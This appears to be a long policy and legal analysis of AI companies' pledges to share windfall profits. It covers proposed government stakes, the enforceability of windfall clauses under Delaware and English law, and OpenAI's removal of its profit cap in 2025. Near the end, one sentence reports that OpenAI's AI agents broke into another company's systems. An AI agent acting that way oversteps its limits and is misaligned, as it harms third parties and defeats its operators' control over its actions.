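OpenAI's record on safety law gives this some support. Its paper proposes audits of AI models and reports of serious incidents. Salvaggio notes that SB 1047, a California bill, would have required both, and that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it. OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which has clashed with OpenAI over state law, called the paper a real improvement on the company's earlier ones but complained about the political group that Brockman funds.

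A government that owns part of an AI company has a further reason to treat it leniently. Werdmuller points out that the government and voters would gain when AI companies rose in value, and that the government would have an incentive to stop that value from falling. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect the managers of a public fund to support sales of AI chips as eagerly as private investors do. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that the large stakes Norway's wealth fund owns in oil companies seem to have made the country slower to act on climate change.

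A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest in regulating it, and the conflict grows with the size of the stake. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and a safety rule cut the company's $850 billion value by a fifth, the government would lose $8.5 billion. With the 50 percent that Senator Sanders wants, it would lose $85 billion, although his plan would also give the government votes and board seats that it could use to change the company from inside.

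A 5 percent stake would increase the government's existing interest in a company's profits by only about a fifth. The government already takes up to 21 percent of those profits in tax, and 5 percent of what remains is about 4 percent of the original profit. But share prices are more visible than tax receipts, so a minister who announced a strict rule could see the same day how much it had cost the fund.

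Werdmuller concedes that governments sometimes regulate what they profit from. Britain collects a lot of tax from fossil fuels but has promoted electric cars, and cigarettes are heavily taxed and tightly controlled. He worries more that a wealth fund would make the income of people who lose their jobs depend on the success of the companies that displaced them.

So far, pledges have done little to reduce political pressure on the companies. Common Dreams' *Public Warning* (2026) reported that campaigners were calling for a tax on the fortunes created by AI share sales on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a month after the company announced the fund. One said the industry would now have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable". But nobody can know which bills legislators would have introduced without the pledges.

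### What labor and the left want instead

Critics on the left agree that companies shouldn't decide what they owe, but they disagree about whether the public should own shares. Senator Sanders's bill would take a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies and pay citizens a 5 percent dividend on it each year. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. If the dividend is 5 percent of the stake's value, the public's half of these four companies would pay out about $190 billion a year, or some $700 for each American adult. At the same rate, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would pay each adult about $8 a year.

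For some supporters of public shares, the money is secondary. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Todd Tucker, who says the bigger reason for such shares is "greater democratic control over our era's most disruptive technology".

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, is skeptical of AI companies giving up shares to the government. Its president, Liz Shuler, said this had not necessarily been the federation's vision of a fairer economy (Mueller, *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). She wants workers to have power over how companies use AI, and plans to pursue this through organizing, elections and state laws. The AFL-CIO's technology institute also helped lead a group of more than 40 organizations that urged Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations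 call on Congress to center workers*, 2026).

The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank, opposes an AI wealth fund, arguing that it would give President Trump more power over AI companies, reward his friends and help inflate a stock market bubble. CEPR would rather have every corporation pay its income tax in non-voting shares, at 21 percent or more, so that companies couldn't escape the tax by hiding profits. In 2021, Altman favored taxing companies in shares for much the same reason.

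Sanders and Schneier suggest separating the money from the control by taxing the energy that data centers use and having public institutions build and run AI models. Switzerland has such a model, Apertus, which they admit doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial ones. The business scholar Christopher Marquis thinks taxes on wealth are overdue but won't be enough by themselves. In *Billionaires Are the Symptom, Not the Disease*, Marquis (2026) argues that wealth will keep concentrating in the same hands until governments confront corporate power directly.

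### The case for taking the money anyway

Defenders of the pledges can accept much of this and still want the money. A right exists only once legislators enact it, and they have been slow. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she sat through nine sessions on AI policy in 2023 and 2024 and heard most of what OpenAI proposed in 2026. She was criticizing the company for offering old ideas without the means to carry them out, but her account also reflects badly on Congress, which had already heard those ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that governments are behind.

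A government may also protect the public's share poorly. CEPR fears that a president would use a wealth fund to reward friends, which is a reason to keep money from the government. Ruth's legal right is worth less if her vote has little effect on the officials who administer it.

If people have a claim to windfall profits because they wrote the text that trained AI models, or because they may lose work to them, people outside the United States hold most of that claim. But a fund that Congress created would mostly help US citizens, the same drawback that O'Keefe and colleagues saw in national taxes. A company's fund could send money to a call center worker in Manila who has no vote in any country where a large AI company is based. The company could also choose to exclude people abroad, as Musk did in promising shares only to American children.

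Giving doesn't prevent taxation. Congress could tax Anthropic next year regardless of what its fund does, and a company can both give money away and support a tax. Wolfolds thinks payments from the fund should add to unemployment insurance and retraining, not replace them. Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may be necessary too.

The difficulty is that a gift might make a law less likely. If Anthropic's fund paid out 5 percent of its roughly $100 billion each year, that would be $5 billion. The dividend in Senator Sanders's bill would be about $190 billion a year. If the gift lowered the bill's chance of passing by more than about 2.6 percentage points, the public could expect to lose more money than it gained. (This counts a dollar as equally useful wherever it goes, which favors the bill if the fund would spend its money on poorer people.)

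Nobody has measured how much companies' gifts make a tax on their profits harder to pass, and the effect of one company's gift may well be close to zero. It would depend a lot on what else the company did. If Anthropic publicly supported a tax on its own profits, its gift would be unlikely to have this effect. A company that gave away $5 billion a year while paying for campaigns against a tax could easily cost the public more than it gave.

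## Whether anyone could make a company pay

If an AI company signed a windfall clause, earned $2.4 trillion in a year and refused to pay the $250.8 billion it owed, a claimant seeking the money would have to show that the directors had the power to promise it, that the promise was binding and that the claimant had standing to sue. The court would then have to grant a worthwhile remedy. A company could also arrange its affairs so that it never owed the money.

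No company is known to have signed a windfall clause, so lawyers can only reason from how judges have treated corporate gifts, charitable pledges and ordinary contracts.

### Could directors promise the money?

Shareholders might object that the directors had no right to give away the company's profits. Delaware judges review corporate gifts under the business judgment rule. They accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had nothing personal to gain and rationally believed that it would benefit the company, even in a way as vague as goodwill.

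O'Keefe and colleagues found that no American court had struck down a corporate gift in the handful of modern challenges. (O'Keefe worked at OpenAI when their report appeared.) But the cases offer weak support for a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars. *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953) concerned a New Jersey manufacturer's gift of $1,500 to Princeton University, and the two sides weren't really opponents. *Theodora v. Henderson* (1969) gave Delaware its test of whether a gift is reasonable.

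A closer case is *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), in which Occidental Petroleum had agreed to pay for a museum to house its chief executive's art collection. One side put the gift at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The Delaware courts let it go ahead without deciding who was right, but they were approving a settlement, which is a less demanding test than a full trial.

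O'Keefe and colleagues want judges to consider only the expected cost on the day of signing, but a judge who assessed the payments in hindsight might also uphold them. Under their schedule, a company owes less than 10 percent of its profit until that profit reaches about 1.9 percent of gross world product. When profit reaches 10 percent of gross world product, the company owes about 18 percent of it, close to the higher estimate in *Kahn*. A judge might still treat a $2 trillion payment differently from the museum donation in that case.

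Shareholders would also have to sue quickly. Delaware courts generally allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duties, and that period starts when the company signs the contract. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that performing it was a continuing wrong. The court disagreed because any wrong had happened at signing.

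A shareholder who sued in time could ask the court to block the payments, but judges are reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent third party. In 2012, a Delaware judge thought shareholders of the energy company El Paso would probably win their case against its merger with Kinder Morgan. He still refused to rewrite the agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never accepted the terms the shareholders wanted. Judges would be less reluctant to take rights away from a distributor that had helped directors deceive their shareholders.

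*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation can pursue the company's mission alongside its stockholders' financial interests. This gives them more freedom to make gifts than directors of an ordinary company, who have to explain how a gift helps the business. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, can also argue that a gift serves its mission.

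Anthropic may need that argument for the shares it set aside. They were worth $70.3 billion at the offer price, and a company that has just reported a large loss can't defend a gift of that size as a modest part of its income. A stockholder vote would help its case, if Anthropic held one. Anthropic also told investors, in the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must balance their interests against other people's.

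The same status also protects directors who give nothing. Under Delaware law, their decision about how to balance competing interests stands if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Directors who spent the whole windfall on cheaper products and safety research would probably meet that test.

Personal ties could cause more trouble than the size of a gift. Delaware judges have doubted whether managers who work for a nonprofit can decide independently on matters concerning one of its major donors. By the same reasoning, Neil Buddy Shah would be wise to stay out of any decision by Anthropic's fund to support the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which he runs.

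English law is more permissive. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's analysis of the clause for companies such as Google DeepMind, found little risk that signing would breach directors' duties. English judges overrule a board only if it acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made.

### What counts as a binding promise?

A company or founder can commit to giving in several ways. From the easiest to undo to the hardest, they are:

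1. A blog post. The company can change its mind and publish another.
2. A charitable pledge. The donor can often withdraw it, but a charity that has relied on it may be able to sue.
3. A charter provision, which is a rule in the company's founding document. The board and stockholders can vote to change it, and the people who were going to receive the money usually have no say.
4. A contract with a named counterparty. The company can't change the terms alone, and the counterparty can sue if the company breaks them.
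5. A completed transfer. The money or shares belong to someone else, and the company needs a legal reason to get them back.

Anthropic announced its fund in a blog post without disclosing who would receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A contract needs reasonably definite terms, so nobody could sue on a promise that doesn't identify who will receive anything, or when.

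Charitable pledges can be easier to enforce than they look, because American judges have traditionally favored charities. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a pledge to a charity as binding even if the charity can't prove that it relied on the money. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two, and her estate owes the rest.

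California and New York are stricter and require the charity to have done something because of the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so California's rule could matter. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause would meet the stricter test, since somebody would have set up a distributor to receive the money.

Probably no one could force the Anthropic co-founders to pay what they have pledged. A hospital that borrowed money to build a new wing because it expected a gift would have to explain why it relied on pledges that promised it nothing in particular and that the company's filings call revocable. The co-founders could make their pledges binding by signing agreements with charities. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit, already has entrepreneurs legally commit to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

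A charter provision binds a company less firmly than a contract because its voting shareholders can usually remove the provision. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* shows that stockholders had this power over the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the public offering. But a charter can also require a particular shareholder's consent to any change. If an independent distributor held a special share with that veto, the charter might be harder to undo than a contract, because the company couldn't simply break it and pay damages.

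A contract does little to bind a company if the other party is unwilling to enforce it. If Anthropic signed a contract with the LLC that holds its fund, it would be promising money to a company it owns, and the LLC would be very unlikely to sue its owner. The two could also agree to cancel the contract.

Competition law could void even a contract with an independent distributor. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if AI companies publicly urged one another to sign, the British competition authority might treat this as coordination between rivals. The contracts would then be void under British law, and the authority could fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. A company might prefer this to making its windfall payments. If it made a profit of $2.4 trillion on revenue of $6 trillion, the maximum fine would be $600 billion, less than three years of those payments.

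According to the analysis, such a ruling is unlikely, but companies should still avoid publicizing their signatures. Those that followed this advice would give up public goodwill, which is one of the main reasons to sign. They would also make it harder to use the shared clause in Bova and colleagues' model, which works only if every company knows that the others have signed.

### Who has standing?

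Under a windfall clause, the distributor could sue as a party to the contract. No pledge that an AI company has actually made is known to give an outside body a comparable right to future payments.

Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it is supposed to serve only if they own enough shares. Delaware requires 2 percent of the shares or, for a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's share price in early December 2026, about 17,000 shares would be enough. For OpenAI as an unlisted company, the threshold would be 2 percent, worth $17 billion at its June 2026 valuation.

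Most shareholders have little reason to demand that their company give more away. A charity might, and one that had received $2 million of Anthropic shares from an employee could meet the threshold for suing. But winning would not entitle anyone to a particular sum.

State attorneys general supervise charities and are usually the only people who can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. They used their influence over OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. They have much less influence over Anthropic, because its fund's shares haven't yet reached a charity.

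O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have poor incentives to pursue such cases. They borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's charter give an outside group the right to monitor its managers and sue them. Similarly, the rules Anthropic has promised to publish could set a minimum yearly payout and let, say, a group of established charities sue for it, which would make the fund much harder to neglect.

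Donors generally can't sue either, unless they attached conditions to their gifts. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, argued in his lawsuit that his gifts came with conditions.

The public usually has no standing to enforce these pledges. A worker who loses her job to AI can't sue a company for breaking a general promise to benefit humanity, even though she may be the kind of person the promise was meant to help. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation also owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in its public benefit.

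A well-designed distributor could give members of the public some rights. In one design by O'Keefe and colleagues, every living person is a beneficiary of a trust and can hold its trustees to account. O'Keefe has since warned that billions of plaintiffs would struggle to coordinate a case against the company, and he prefers a few recipients with a strong reason to sue. The two ideas are compatible if a single distributor can sue the company and members of the public can sue the distributor.

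### What would a court award?

If the company has earned the windfall and refuses to pay, the case should be fairly straightforward. The contract and the company's accounts determine the amount, and a judge can order the company to pay it.

Contract law is a weak deterrent because it adds no punishment for refusing to pay. A company that refused and lost in court would owe only interest and legal fees on top of the original $250.8 billion. If it had even a one in ten chance of winning, refusing would save it about $25 billion on average before those costs, though the damage to its reputation might outweigh that.

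The contract can't easily add a penalty for refusing to pay, because English and American courts don't enforce penalties for breaking a contract. A clause that doubled the debt whenever the company refused to pay would probably fail. In England, a payment counts as a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

The distributor would have a much harder time if the company broke the contract before any windfall arrived, for instance by secretly selling its best AI system. The distributor would then be claiming payments that might never have come due. English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. They generally value the loss on the date of the breach and compensate only losses that both sides could have regarded as reasonably likely when they signed. If the loss depends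 on uncertain events, the judge estimates the chances but awards nothing for a loss that is merely speculative.

Suppose the AI system had a 30 percent chance of producing $1 trillion of payments to the distributor. The distributor's expected loss is then $300 billion. A judge who thought the chance was 1 percent would award $10 billion, and one who thought the payments were impossible would award nothing. The company knows more than anyone about the system's prospects and has a strong incentive to play them down in court.

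*England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that weak remedies could make the clause practically unenforceable in England. That may be too pessimistic now, because the author shelved the project in 2023 and a judge in 2026 would find large AI profits easier to believe. But a windfall would still be unprecedented, and the distributor would have to prove that a particular piece of software was likely to produce one.

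A judge can also order a company to keep its promise instead of paying damages. This remedy, called specific performance, would avoid the guesswork about value. English judges order it only if damages would be inadequate, which is hard to show when the promise was to pay money. They also won't order it if it would force the company to break a contract with another buyer who acted in good faith.

There are several possible repairs, none of them certain to work:

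- The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, so that the company couldn't later call it speculation. An English judge might strike this out as a disguised penalty.
- A panel of experts could value the loss. The company would try to appoint skeptics, and it would still know more than the panel did.
- The distributor could give something in return for the promise, such as help with the company's other charitable grants. English law enforces a one-sided promise if the company signs it as a deed, but judges won't order specific performance of it.
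- The contract could name specific performance as the main remedy. English judges dislike having their discretion limited in this way, although Delaware's often respect such terms in merger agreements.
- The company could promise a special class of shares instead of cash. A judge is more likely to order the company to hand over something that the distributor can't buy elsewhere.

The last of these looks the most useful, because a shareholder would also benefit from some transactions a company might use to avoid a cash payment. But it has to happen early, because unless an English company's rules already allow for such shares, creating them takes 75 percent of the shareholders' votes, which are harder to win once the shares are valuable.

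### Could the company outspend everyone else?

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who has since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2020 that a company that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the contract have to anticipate that effort on a tiny budget, long before anyone knows whether there will be a windfall. If they spent $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much.

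Leike looked for legal battles anywhere near that lopsided. In the McLibel case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair. His other example was the American tobacco settlement, in which the states' legal fees alone exceeded $8 billion. Courts have therefore never shown they can cope with a ratio of a million to one.

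His $10 trillion is roughly what the company would owe under Bostrom's original ceiling of $1 trillion. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule it would owe about $2 trillion, still more than enough for his argument. But spending that much would be rational only if it guaranteed that the company would escape paying. The first billion dollars would hire the best lawyers in the world, and the next trillion would probably add little. O'Keefe agreed with a commenter who made this point, and said it was part of the reason he wasn't convinced.

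O'Keefe also proposed ways to strengthen the claimant's position. The company could agree in advance to pay the legal fees of whoever tried to enforce the clause. The contract could include standard loan terms that control how a borrower keeps its accounts and where it is based. He thought the best option was to turn the promise into a security (a financial asset like a bond), which would probably be easier to enforce.

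Leike's ratio also compares the cost of writing the contract with the cost of attacking it decades later. By then, the distributor would have a claim worth $2 trillion a year, and lawyers and lenders would be eager to finance the case in return for a share. The tobacco case supports this, since the states' lawyers worked for fees that depended on winning.

But money can't fix a badly written contract. The company needs only one loophole, and the distributor would be stuck with wording from decades earlier. The company might also search for loopholes with better AI than anyone else has. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that a company this powerful might also bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, which no contract can do much to prevent.

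### How a company could avoid owing anything

The most obvious way to avoid paying is to move profits to another company in the same group. If only the parent signed, a subsidiary could earn the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Ordinary accounting already includes a majority-owned subsidiary's profits in the parent's results.

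A signatory could still avoid most of its payment by moving its AI business into a new company in which it owns less than half. For example, it could keep 49 percent and give the other 51 percent directly to its own shareholders. If the new company earned $2.4 trillion, the signatory would count only its 49 percent, or $1.18 trillion, just below the windfall threshold. It would owe about $11 billion instead of $250.8 billion, although the same people would own the whole business. The contract could prevent this by requiring any company that takes over the AI business to sign the clause as well.

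Selling the AI business to a company outside the group is harder to stop, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would rarely make sense. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that. Shareholders would get $1 trillion if the company kept the business. If the company sold it for $1.5 trillion, the clause would take two-thirds of the price, leaving shareholders $500 billion. They would need a price of more than $3 trillion to come out ahead, and then the distributor would lose nothing.

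This assumes that the price reflects what the business is worth and that the company receives it as profit. A large shareholder who privately expects a windfall could press the company to sell early, while outsiders still value the business at $100 billion. A profit of $100 billion falls in the first bracket, so the distributor would get nothing. If the buyer paid in its own shares and the company passed them on to its shareholders, those shareholders would still benefit from the later windfall.

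To win damages, the distributor would have to prove that the business was worth enough on the day of the sale to trigger the clause. To get the sale reversed, it would also have to prove that the buyer acted in bad faith. A company can transfer the rights to software instantly, so a judge would probably have no chance to stop the sale.

American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and a deliberate sale of this kind would probably breach it. English judges rarely imply such a duty, and they have often interpreted even written good-faith clauses narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends specific restrictions as well, such as requiring the company to give the distributor a day's notice before it exchanges rights in its technology for another company's shares.

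The company might also reduce what it owes by buying things from its shareholders at inflated prices, which would pay them before the money counts as profit. A company with $1.6 trillion in profit owes $90.8 billion. If it had overpaid by $400 billion for computing power from a firm its shareholders own, its profit would be $1.2 trillion and it would owe $10.8 billion. The shareholders would have the $400 billion, and the distributor would have lost $80 billion. Dividends wouldn't work, because companies pay them from what remains after their debts, and a binding windfall payment is a debt.

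Tax authorities often deal with similar tricks, with mixed success. The contract could require fair prices for deals with shareholders and let the distributor inspect the accounts. Using the company's market value as the trigger would also help, although a large overpayment to shareholders would lower it too.

A distributor that owned ordinary shares would have better protection against some of these methods. If it owned 10 percent of the signatory, it would receive 10 percent of any shares the company handed out after a sale or split. It would still lose money if the company overpaid selected shareholders, but it could sue as a shareholder.

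### How the pledges compare

The table applies these tests to the main pledges as they stood in early December 2026.

| Pledge | Power to give | Binding? | Who could sue? | What could a court do? | Easiest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, if a company signed | Strong if a windfall is still unlikely at signing | Yes, as a contract | The distributor | Order payment of sums due, or estimate damages for an early breach | Sell the AI business early |
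| OpenAI Foundation's existing shares | Already used | Yes, as a completed transfer | State attorneys general | Protect the charity's assets | Hold the shares and give slowly |
| Anthropic's first 5 percent | Probably sufficient | Not toward anyone outside Anthropic | Probably no intended recipient | Little until the shares reach a charity | Keep the shares in the LLC |
| Anthropic's milestone shares | Probably sufficient | No, the board decides | Probably nobody | Probably nothing | Add no shares |
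| Anthropic co-founders' 80 percent | Full, since the shares are their own | No, unless they sign agreements with recipients | Probably nobody | Probably nothing | Withdraw the pledge |
| OpenAI's reported offer to the US government | Probably sufficient | No signed agreement is publicly known | The government, if OpenAI signs | Perhaps order the transfer, if OpenAI signs | Never sign |
| Musk's SpaceX shares for children | Full, since the shares are his own | Probably not until he delivers them | Probably nobody before delivery | Protect the children's ownership after delivery | Never deliver them |

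## What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI wrote a profit cap into its agreements with investors in 2019 and removed it in October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion. Two state attorneys general had by then forced OpenAI to drop a plan to end its nonprofit's control, but they allowed the company to remove the cap.

### The design of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. To raise the money from investors, it created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board.

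OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor in advance, and employees who received stakes had capped returns too. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested. An investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion, so if the stake would otherwise have earned $300 billion, the other $200 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap had a big advantage over the windfall clause, which requires a company to hand over money it already owns. OpenAI's investors had agreed before investing that they would not own any profits above their caps, so the nonprofit didn't have to rely on anyone's generosity later. The cap would also have captured much more of a windfall. The windfall clause takes at most half of each extra dollar of profit, whereas the nonprofit would have received every dollar above the caps. If investors and employees were entitled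 to $1 trillion in total and OpenAI had $10 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion.

The cap could also have reduced investors' pressure on OpenAI to release risky products, because an investor who had already received the maximum would gain nothing from further profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts to investors. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their returns.

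The main weakness was that the nonprofit's board could give up the claim it was supposed to protect. Investors were unlikely to object, and members of the public couldn't sue. Only the attorneys general were well placed to intervene.

A cap of 100 times the original investment was also very high. TechCrunch reported worries in 2019 that the change might leave OpenAI no different from other AI startups. But OpenAI has since grown enough to put even this limit within reach. It was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ignoring dilution from later share sales, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $8.5 billion would by then have made 100 times their investment.

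### How high the later caps were

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of that round, and OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap (Fortune, 2019). OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples for later investors. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

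Evidence of Microsoft's terms emerged in May 2026, during a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment, California Insider reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a goal, but the sevenfold return fits Altman's "single digits" and the figure probably served as the cap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

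The $92 billion would also rise each year by inflation plus 20 percent. The table shows how much this could raise the maximum return on $1 billion if Microsoft received no payments in the meantime.

| Terms | Most that $1 billion could return |
|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | $100 billion |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | About $7 billion |
| Microsoft, after 10 years of 20% rises | About $44 billion, plus inflation |
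| Microsoft, after 25 years of 20% rises | About $675 billion, plus inflation |
| Any shareholder since October 2025 | No limit |

Very few companies grow by 20 percent a year above inflation for decades. If OpenAI grew more slowly than that, Microsoft's maximum would grow faster than the company, and the nonprofit might never receive its share. Payments to Microsoft would presumably have slowed the maximum's growth. Even so, before it removed the cap, OpenAI had already weakened its promise a good deal in contracts that the public couldn't read.

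### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 Altman told his staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the next year. The company first confirmed the plan publicly that December, according to Fortune (2024). The original proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former employees asked both attorneys general to block the conversion. Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc* lists the former employees' appeal among its warnings to donors.

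In May 2025, OpenAI backed down and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI still defended its plans to Bonta, writing in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions".

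The May announcement also said that OpenAI would drop the profit cap and give everyone ordinary shares. The old structure had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", the company wrote in a passage quoted by Mint, but not in a world with many great AI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

This reasoning works better for a high cap than for a low one. If competition prevents any company from dominating, hardly any investor will make 100 times their money, so a cap at that level makes little difference. But leaving it in place would then cost investors very little. A cap of seven times would still matter, because a company can be successful enough to reach it without dominating.

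Investors seem to have wanted the caps removed. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced in March 2025 that it might halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* takes the reported pressure to remove the caps as a sign that investors expected enormous returns. Investors may also have disliked the complexity of OpenAI's structure, though Obsolete doubts that this bothered them more than the caps did.

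### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. At the company's value of about $500 billion, OpenAI divided the ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times its starting level after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets, but OpenAI's description doesn't include the number. If the price rose to 12 times its starting level in 2035 and fell back to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get no shares from the warrant.

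Microsoft's early agreements gave it no rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, Piedmont Exedra reported. The new deal ended Microsoft's profit cap and, according to Fortune (2025), also gives it access to the technology until 2032, including to AGI models verified by an independent panel. In return, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

Taylor announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. He gave no deadline for spending it.

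### What the attorneys general required

California set its conditions in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's are much the same. The main ones are:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI model.
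- The chair of that committee sits only on the Foundation's board. At least one other director had to do the same within a year.
- The company gives the Foundation the staff, technology and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or weaker rights for its special shares.

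None of the conditions specifies how much the public must receive. California's agreement sets no minimum payout and no minimum stake for the Foundation. OpenAI can sell new shares that dilute the Foundation's stake along with every other shareholder's. California relied on the terms being financially fair to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze them. The announcement from Jennings's office doesn't include the adviser's figures.

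California can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The profit cap had no comparable protection. The other parties to OpenAI's investment contracts were the investors, who stood to gain if the cap disappeared.

By September 2026 OpenAI had met some of the conditions, but others were hard to check from outside, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The update came from lawyers and policy staff at two groups critical of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested model delays twice. But OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director, who was due by late October. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, the campaign listed OpenAI as "potentially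 noncompliant" with the condition on safety decisions.

### The old claim against the new one

Suppose OpenAI has a total value of *V* to distribute, and the investors and employees with capped returns are entitled to at most *C* in total. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until *V* passed *C*, and then *V* − *C*. With 26 percent of the shares, it would receive 0.26*V*.

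The two claims are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or when *V* is about 1.35*C*. The new shares are worth more below that point, and the old claim is worth more above it. OpenAI's total for *C* is not publicly known, so the table assumes $1 trillion.

| Value to distribute | Nonprofit's old claim | Nonprofit's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
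| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The change therefore leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI fails or does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was designed for.

A deal can do this and still be fair at the price on the day. Suppose OpenAI has ten equally likely futures, and is worth $300 billion in nine of them and $2.3 trillion in the tenth, for an average of $500 billion. With *C* at $1 trillion, the old claim pays nothing in the first nine and $1.3 trillion in the tenth, an average of $130 billion. The new stake pays $78 billion in the first nine and $598 billion in the tenth, which also averages $130 billion, so a financial adviser could honestly call the trade even.

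But the trade leaves the nonprofit with less money in the one future where AI has made a single company enormously valuable, which is probably also when the most people will have lost work. The new stake is better for a charity that wants a steady budget, but the old claim is much better for insuring the public against a windfall that goes to a few shareholders.

The trade is fair in this example only because *C* is $1 trillion. If the capped claims came to $400 billion, the old claim would be worth $190 billion on average, and the nonprofit would have given up $60 billion of expected value. Without knowing *C*, outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

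### What the formula leaves out

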